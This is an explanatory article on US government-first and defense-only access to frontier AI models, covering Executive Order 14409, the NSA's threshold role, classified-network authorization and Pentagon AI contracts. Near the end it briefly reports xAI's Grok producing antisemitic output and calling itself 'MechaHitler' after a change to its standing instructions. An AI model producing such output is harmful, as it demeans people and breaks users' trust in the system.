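# Government-first and defense-only deployment of frontier AI models

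## What government-first and defense-only access mean

Government-first access means that government agencies use an AI model for their own work before the developer offers it to everyone. Defense-only access means that the developer supplies a model only to national security users and never releases it generally. These users are people and agencies that use AI for defense, intelligence or the protection of government networks. Both practices are recent, and the best-documented cases come from the United States, where private companies build the models and sell them to both the public and the government.

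Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the term a moving benchmark. The report puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and says that other American companies, and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, are also building frontier models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer computes in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy. Most customers never have the file. They send questions over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the servers send back answers.

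### How a developer releases a model

Developers usually release a new model in stages. During internal use, employees try it on programming and research, and the developer learns how well it does ordinary work and where it obviously fails. These users are few, skilled and friendly to the company. In outside testing, independent evaluators or government scientists probe for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, but they learn only about the dangers they think to test for. In a limited preview, customers selected by the developer then use the model for real work. They find problems that the tests didn't cover, but they have little reason to abuse the model.

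General release opens the model to anyone with an account. Strangers try to defeat its safeguards, people find unplanned uses, and rare faults begin to show. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a preview of ten thousand conversations, but it will appear about a hundred times in a hundred million. Deployment feedback is what a developer learns about a model's faults from its use outside the company, and most of it comes from general release because that is when the model has the most conversations.

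The government can now affect how long a stage lasts. OpenAI planned to launch its model GPT-5.6 Sol openly on June 26, 2026, but at the Trump administration's request it gave the model only to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default. By July 8, the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

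### Four arrangements that news reports merge

Under testing access, a government body receives a model only to evaluate it, not to use it for its own work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, it has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weakened safeguards for the tests. At most, this testing delays public access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as providing for access both before and after public release, and the quoted wording does not require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

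Government-first access begins when officials start using an unreleased model. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. Mythos had strong hacking skills, and the public could not yet use it. If the developer later releases the model, the public gets the same capability. Until then, the government can do things that people outside it cannot.

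A month later, the White House formalized early access in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. The order tells the NSA's director to determine which models are "covered frontier models", those with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. Developers may then voluntarily give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, organizations outside government that may use a model before its general release. This period ends when trusted partners get the model, although O'Brien describes it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between release to trusted partners and public release.

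The White House order also does not say plainly whether the 30 days are for testing or for use. The Congressional Research Service describes a window in which the government examines new systems, but another section of the order has the government's civilian cybersecurity agency help other agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, obtain covered frontier models as security tools. The NSA's position makes the distinction even less clear. It has a key role in the voluntary testing program, and *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of its top officials wants access to "all" AI models. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

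Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models announced in June 2025 for US national security customers, is an example of defense-only access. Some agencies already had the models when Anthropic announced them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*. The public can't use such models and knows their behavior mainly from the developer's description. But the public doesn't necessarily miss out on a capability, because the developer may sell a public model of similar strength at the same time.

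A government edition is a commercial assistant that is released to the public first and then offered to government users on approved infrastructure, with the same or nearly the same model underneath. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) added it to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported the addition, though readers could take the title to mean that only the military has the model. xAI's Grok was added the same day, and Google's Gemini was already on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

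A government edition does not reduce public access, but government users have to wait for it, and sometimes it is a lesser product. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it inside an inbox or build agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). This is one anonymous person's experience, and the complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the War Department's statement in May 2026 that the platform had hundreds of thousands of them.

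### How a model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, a number that reflects how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or exposure would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network and computing agency, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and a level 2 service can share a cloud with ordinary customers. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, along with the unclassified data of national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

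The DISA guide stops at secret and does not define level 7. Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while Martin (2026) writes in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that levels 6 and 7 both handle information up to secret. Breaking Defense's description is more plausible, because level 6 already covers secret information and a second level with the same limit would have no obvious purpose. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks at both levels.

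At level 6 the provider has to build the whole service on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its other systems. Users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such copy, Azure Government Secret, which US citizens with security clearances operate from three regions more than 500 miles apart.

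The copy must be authorized before anyone can use it. An accredited outside assessor checks the service against the security requirements, some part of the Pentagon sponsors it, and DISA then grants a provisional authorization. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, this approval covers a particular service, not the company behind it. A developer whose assistant runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's approved cloud therefore inherits the cloud's security controls but needs a separate approval for the assistant. An official of the organization that wants the service must then sign an authorization to operate, accepting the risk to the organization's information. An authorization signed by a single component of the Pentagon, such as one military service, covers use only in that component. The whole process is slow. Microsoft spent years investing in specialized infrastructure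 before Pentagon agencies could use OpenAI's models through its cloud, and then only for less sensitive information, as Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*.

A developer can replace a model overnight, rewrite its standing instructions and watch for misuse when the model runs on the open internet, but not when it runs on an isolated network. There, the weights sit on machines the developer cannot reach, and they stay unchanged until somebody brings in a new version and the network's owners accept it. No data comes back to the developer either, and because users' questions and the answers may be secret, its ordinary staff cannot look at them to see what went wrong. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that the isolation that protects an operation can also keep the vendor from fixing bugs or correcting harmful behavior.

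Anthropic has made the same point in court, where it is fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government had suggested that the company might tamper with its tools during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a March 2026 filing that the company had never been able to shut Claude off or alter its functions once the military had it running (quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April the company told an appeals court that it has no access after deployment and no "kill switch", according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though the claim fits how isolated networks work. The claim also covers only the period after deployment. A developer still shapes how a model behaves before handing it over,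 and Anthropic's response to that concern was that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

### From bans to contracts

A few years earlier, most of these companies officially refused such work. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, eventually promised that Google would not develop AI for weapons. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. The company explained that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools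 with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Meta had also barred military use of its Llama models. By November 2024, Hays found, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all looking for military business. Hays attributed the change to the enormous cost of building models, the size of Pentagon contracts, a friendlier political climate, and layoffs that had made employees less willing to protest. In February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), Google dropped its pledge on both uses. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded contracts to four frontier developers.

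### Four views and five questions

Now that the outright bans are gone, people disagree about terms. Some think national security agencies should get new capabilities first so they can fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Others mainly want the military to get commercial models as quickly as companies sell them, and care more about avoiding delay than about getting them first. A third group opposes both and favors general release with few, public exceptions. A fourth view is more about use than timing. Its supporters want limits on what the military may do with a model, and want those limits to hold even when the government asks to waive them. This view is compatible with any of the other three.

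Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether government users actually get models before the public does and whether a head start protects defenders. Other factual questions are how models made for defense users differ from public ones, what feedback a developer loses when the public does not use a model, and whether classified use can provide feedback of its own.

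## The case for giving national security agencies new capabilities first

Large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed, some of which let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. Finding them used to take scarce experts a long time, but the newest models do it quickly. Claude Mythos can discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Such a list is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so it matters who gets the model first.

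Another premise of the head-start argument is that attackers will soon have comparable tools whatever the developer does. General release would give attackers the model. If the developer never released it, a competitor would probably build something similar. DiMolfetta notes that several developers have introduced models with similar capabilities since Anthropic unveiled Mythos. A developer can therefore influence who gets the capability first and how long they have it before others do, but probably can't keep it from attackers permanently.

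Defenders also need more time than attackers do. They have to run the model over their systems, confirm each reported flaw, write and test a patch, and install it on every affected machine. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in an agency's systems and engineers can repair 20 a day. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers start with 1,000 open flaws. If the agency gets it 30 days earlier, 400 would remain, and a 50-day head start would be enough to repair them all.

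The last step in the argument is that the agencies that protect military networks, hospitals, banks and power companies should have the model before general release. On this view, these systems come first because a failure there harms many people who had no say in which software the operator bought. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it delayed publication of Mythos and gave a preview to 150 organizations involved in cyber defense, though the company, not a government, chose them.

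Most of this argument rests on factual questions about whether models find exploitable flaws at this rate, how fast competitors catch up, and how many repairs can be made in a month. It also requires that the model not leak during the interval and that the agencies spend the interval on repairs. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

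The value judgments concern whose systems deserve protection first, how long the public should wait for a useful product, and whether better espionage counts as a benefit. According to DiMolfetta's summary, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. People who mainly want the United States to be stronger than those countries will count the second use in favor of early access. It will worry anyone more concerned with software safety, because a flaw that an agency saves for spying stays open on everyone else's machines too.

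### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The White House order of June 2, 2026 sets up most of the mechanisms this argument relies on, including one for fixing vulnerabilities. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritize the defense of military, intelligence and civilian networks. In the same period the Treasury was to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms them, and sets priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators can volunteer to work with it. A head start does little good without something like the clearinghouse, because finding a flaw early helps nobody until someone fixes it. The Congressional Research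 Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

Another part of the order, on access, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack, and to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

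The drafters did not make clear which determination they meant. DiMolfetta reads it as the decision that a particular model meets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office reads the order as letting the director decide when to share assessments with AI developers. The grammar allows all three readings, and in each the other officials only advise.

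Developers have no say in the designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. Koopman wrote that a company can't decline the label even if it declines to hand over its model. But the label alone doesn't require the company to do anything, and the order sets no penalty for refusing access.

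A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to select the trusted partners. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements over them. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. That would be hard to reconcile with the stated purpose of partner access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but outsiders could not tell whether it had happened as long as the selection stayed secret.

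The order explains why the partners get early access but not why the government does, which makes it even less clear whether the 30 days are for testing or for use.

The section on frontier models ends with a clause saying that it should not be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The clause applies only to that section. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed the public's access to them. The Center for American Progress concludes that the program is voluntary in name only. That overstates what the text says, but a company deciding whether to cooperate also has to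 consider government actions such as the export controls.

### The thirty days end when partners get the model

The order puts the government first, then partners, then the public. Its term for the second group, "other trusted partners", suggests that the drafters also considered the government a trusted partner.

Many press accounts shorten the sequence. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) correctly reports that the order asks companies to share previews with the government before public release, but it leaves out the partners. Breaking Defense describes a single 30-day window "prior to publication" for both agencies and selected companies, which differs from the order's arrangement.

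The difference can add weeks to the public's wait. If an agency gets a model on September 1 and uses the full 30 days, partners receive it on October 1. If they then have it to themselves for six weeks, the public gets it on November 12, rather than on October 1 as the shortened account implies. The government's period could also be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum and a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. The order doesn't cover a developer that plans no partner stage, which would leave no date to count back from.

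This sequence fits the head-start argument less well than it first appears. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. Those companies run many of the systems that need repair, and software makers normally write the patches for commercial products. If repair were the only aim, all these companies should start on the same day as the agencies, not up to a month later. A supporter could answer that officials have to examine a model before they can judge who may safely receive it, or that military networks matter most. Both answers are reasonable, but the first describes testing rather than repair, and the second is a value judgment.

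### The 90-day draft

By early May, some officials wanted a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which credits the New York Times. In *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), Nextgov/FCW cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, and judged that the administration's plans favored the intelligence agencies.

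President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony a few hours before. The draft then leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The order Trump signed twelve days later differs very little from the draft. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), finds two notable changes. The government's period of access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult. The draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, word for word.

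So the scheme Trump turned down was not compulsory. He told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and said he worried about losing the American lead over China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributed the decision to Trump's dislike of regulation and to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who also "hated it". Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke with Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources credited the three with stopping the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. One of those sources said OpenAI supported the order.

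Gizmodo, drawing partly on Politico, reports that Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary program might one day become mandatory. Politico also gave a more mundane explanation, that the leading chief executives couldn't attend and would have sent lower-level people to the photo opportunity. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to Trump urging him to sign.

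The length of the window seems to have been the decisive objection, because it is the main thing that changed. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases. Other complaints would apply equally to the signed order, including the concern that a voluntary program can become mandatory. One industry source had asked Axios why the Treasury, of all departments, should have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, and the Treasury kept that role.

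In all of these accounts, the dispute was over how much delay developers would tolerate, and nobody argued about how long repairs take. With the invented numbers above, 90 days is more than enough to fix every flaw, while 30 days leaves 400 open. Real repair rates might make 30 days ample or 90 too short, but the length of a head start meant for repairs should be based on how long the repairs take.

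The signed order also doesn't say what officials should do if they find a model dangerous. Sources pointed out this gap before the planned ceremony, and Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (May 2026) that the draft would put off the question.

### The framework since August

The agencies had until August 1 to write the detailed framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. The official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

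Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people the White House briefed on August 4, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the government's 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

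Some of this addresses weak points in the head-start argument. Secure storage and access logs lower the risk of a leak. A nearly finished model is a better guide to what attackers will eventually have. Reviewing it can also overlap with the developer's final launch preparations, which makes Sacks's claim about delays more believable.

However, leaving out open-weight models weakens the argument. Anyone can download these models' weights, so attackers get them on the same day as defenders and can strip out the safeguards. If an open-weight model matched a covered model at hacking, its release would end the head start. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (August 2026) that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering adding open-weight models, but DiMolfetta still described them as excluded at the end of the month.

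It is not publicly clear which companies have joined the program. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended White House meetings on the framework, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On August 27 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described "a lot of conversations" with the industry, but he named no companies and did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta cautioned that these remarks did not show that the program was fully operating.

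Secrecy may keep participation down. People in the industry told Semafor in August that companies that missed the briefing might not opt in because they know too little about the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner listed open questions that include who has access to it and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. Industry had raised a similar worry about the May draft, because allied countries want to run their own safety tests.

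The framework has no known members. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes that agreement as being about independent audits and companies' internal controls. Signing it is not evidence that a company gives the NSA early access to anything.

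### Whether the NSA should set the threshold

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Breaking into networks gives it an interest in flaws staying unrepaired. The order also gives it influence over the threshold that determines which models the government can ask to see early, and a lower threshold covers more models. Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models" need not be sinister, but it shows that the agency would favor a low threshold. Because the tests and the threshold are secret, a developer that thinks the NSA has set the threshold too low has little evidence to support a complaint.

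The Federation of American Scientists makes a related objection. If one official both writes and applies the standard, no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake, whatever the official's motives. Some members of Congress would give the job to a different agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill for civilian-led oversight, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reported. The Commerce Department's testing center would be the natural candidate, but Senator Budd's office cites reports that the center has been told to stop publishing its findings.

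Supporters of the NSA's role have a good case that the agency is competent to test models. Judging whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool takes people who know how skilled hackers work, and the NSA employs many of them. Some of the tests also have to stay secret, because publishing them would show attackers which techniques worry the government and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. The NSA is also responsible for defense, so it too is harmed when flaws in American networks go unfixed.

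This answer is a better reason for the NSA to help design the tests than for its director to have the last word. The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the two roles. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the institutes run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors with only a modest delay. It would do less about the NSA's interest in unrepaired flaws, because the centers work under Pentagon contracts and so are not independent of the military.

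A rule about the flaws would address that interest more directly. It could require the NSA to report any vulnerability it finds with a borrowed model to the software's maker within a fixed number of days. The order contains no such rule. It does make the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, so the framework could include one, but the White House has not published those requirements.

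## The case for giving the military commercial models at commercial speed

Many defense officials think the military's main problem with AI is that it adopts new models too late. They argue that companies already build the best models, so the Pentagon should buy commercial models from several companies and install each new version about as soon as it comes out.

The case is partly financial. In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth counts on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. A government program would struggle to match that investment, so the Pentagon would probably do better to buy commercial models quickly than to spend longer developing its own.

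Models also become outdated quickly. If a developer releases a major model every four months and the military takes a year to install each one, military users are always three releases behind the public. If installation takes 30 days, they have the newest model about three-quarters of the time. Foreign militaries can probably get access to a public American model soon after launch, directly or through intermediaries, so a slow Pentagon could fall behind rivals using an American product.

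This approach would burden the public less than giving the government a head start, because nobody outside government would have to wait for a model. Nobody would have to set a secret threshold or choose trusted partners either. But the military can also expect less from it, since a product that anyone can buy gives no advantage by itself. In the memo, Hegseth answers that the advantage comes from what the military adds, including two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations that he claims no other military can replicate.

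### The July 2025 contracts

The Pentagon adopted this approach on a small scale on July 14, 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". The office described its policy as "commercial-first".

The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists only three awards from that office. OpenAI is missing because it had received its award a month earlier. xAI isn't listed by name either, but it evidently signed through AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company that is on the list.

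Each award was a prototype "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and lets an agency try out new technology quickly. The notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, after one year of work. Anthropic, however, announced a two-year agreement, and *HQ08832590014*, the agreement's entry in the contract database HigherGov, gives an end date of July 14, 2027. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows an extension to June 2027.

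These agreements started as small trials. The $200 million in the headlines was a maximum, and at signing the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company, about 1% of that maximum and about $8 million for all four. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's total in the database had increased by one dollar. Such records can lag and may not include classified work, so the companies could have earned more by other routes.

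The parties also described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) emphasized administration, with examples such as improving health care for service members and their families, making acquisition data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. The Department of War's notice of the same award refers to "warfighting and enterprise domains". The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have expected mostly office work. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon hadn't specified which missions the program would support.

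These contracts added direct work with the developers, but most Pentagon staff did not need them to use a chatbot. The CDAO was already giving the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the secretary's office access to many of the latest models through an Army platform, and it was building models into the Pentagon's own data systems.

### What the companies and the Pentagon agreed to share

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives a fuller account of that work, based on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies agreed to provide access to their best large language models, the type behind chatbots, and to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for information sharing in both directions.

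The companies could receive military benchmark datasets (sets of test problems), the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. One stated purpose of the briefings is to inform the "development / release of technologies", so military concerns could influence what a company builds or releases for everyone, although nothing in The Intercept's account shows that this has happened.

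In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform, how people use them and how the technology is likely to develop. Google would also report on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on responsible AI. Some briefings would be classified. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

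The agreements also provide for "risk forecasting", in which a developer predicts the dangers of its own upcoming products so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic described its forecasting work more narrowly, as anticipating how adversaries might use AI.

Supporters of commercial speed see most of this as what a buyer needs. A new model doesn't come with instructions for planning a supply route, and its developers are well placed to help officers work out what it can and can't do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf would rely on independent assessment instead. The conflict is real, but the developer is often the only party with anything to report about a model that doesn't exist yet.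 The Pentagon could listen to the developer's forecast and still have someone else test the finished model.

### Whether the briefings give early knowledge of unreleased models

The contracts probably give officials limited advance knowledge of new models that most customers don't get. They provide for briefings on "current or likely future frontier AI applications" and for help in understanding the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". A company would find it hard to forecast the risks of its next model without revealing something about it. An official might learn in March, for example, that a model due in May will be much better at writing software.

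A briefing about a model does not let an analyst use it, so it is neither government-first access nor testing access. Such briefings are also not limited to the military. When OpenAI launched its government program in June 2025, it offered federal, state and local governments "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan ahead. Large software companies commonly show their plans to big customers for the same reason.

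Planning ahead matters a lot to the military because its main problem is getting models late. If officials know roughly what is coming, they can reserve computing capacity, start the security paperwork and decide which offices should try the model first. The briefings would then shorten the military's wait after public release without giving it the model early.

A company's "best" model may be one it hasn't released, and The Intercept's summary doesn't make clear whether the promise of access to the best models covers unreleased ones. The redacted contracts don't clarify this either. Later versions added new deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment, which extended the company's work to classified networks. The Intercept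 was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other contractors when it published its account.

Even the readable pages need some caution. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the version of OpenAI's contract with a disputed clause about refusals was a draft, which the government released by mistake. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that version as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the two sides discussed and of the provisions that recur in all four agreements, but weaker evidence for any single clause in one company's amendments. No published term gives the Pentagon use of an unreleased model, but such a term can't be ruled out because the deliverables are hidden.

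### Thirty days from public release

In a memo of January 9, 2026, under the heading "AI Model Parity", Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models could be deployed "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline was to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models. A vendor with a slightly weaker model could therefore beat one with a better model if it could get its model onto military networks faster.

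The memo gives tests of "model objectivity" the same status as this criterion. It also calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use", which is the subject of a separate dispute.

Several other provisions address the causes of delay. Hegseth wants "reciprocity" in authorizations to operate, so that one part of the Pentagon accepts an approval that another has already given. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. New systems must be modular so that program managers can replace one component, such as a model, without rebuilding the rest. The CDAO must measure how quickly its main AI projects deploy their work and report the results every month.

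The memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and it doesn't specify whether a model counts as deployed once it reaches the unclassified platform GenAI.mil or only when it is also on secret networks. Elsewhere it describes GenAI.mil as a way to put leading models in the hands of three million personnel "at all classification levels", so the goal clearly includes both. An official who wanted to report success could still choose the easier definition.

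The 30 days clearly run from public release, while the 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 comes before release to trusted partners. The two policies can coexist because they serve different users. If the NSA begins using a model on September 1 and the public gets it on November 12, the parity deadline for the rest of the Pentagon is December 12. An NSA analyst could then have the model 102 days before a supply clerk on an Army base.

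Because the memo counts days from public release, the public usually uses a model first. A military that installs the model on day 25 benefits from more than three weeks of deployment feedback and any fixes the developer has made in that time. Hegseth doesn't present the public as a tester, and the memo doesn't explain why the count starts there. The most likely explanation is that public release is when the military can first be seen to have fallen behind.

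The benefit shrinks as the Pentagon installs models sooner. Thirty days is a maximum, and nothing in the memo discourages installation on launch day, when the developer has learned almost nothing from public use. Faster installation brings more capability but less information about the model's faults. Officials might reasonably accept that tradeoff for drafting emails and refuse it for intelligence assessments, but the memo sets one deadline for all uses.

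The buyer also has to take seriously the faults that the public finds. xAI still won its award in July 2025, shortly after an update led its chatbot Grok to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler", as Albon noted. That decision may be defensible, because Khlaaf traced the episode to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions, and a government edition can have different instructions from the public one. But the episode also showed how easily a vendor can change a model's behavior.

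The parity rule is measured from a model's public release date, so it can't be applied to models that are never released publicly, such as custom models like Claude Gov or models that a developer holds back as too dangerous. The commercial-speed view therefore depends on developers releasing their best models to the public. If they began to keep their strongest models for selected customers, the Pentagon could meet its 30-day target every time and still be using second-rate models.

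### Seven companies, then eight

News reports from May 1, 2026 give different counts of the companies the Pentagon had just approved for its classified networks. That morning, the Pentagon named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle hours later. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports both the original seven and the addition, and the current version of the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight.

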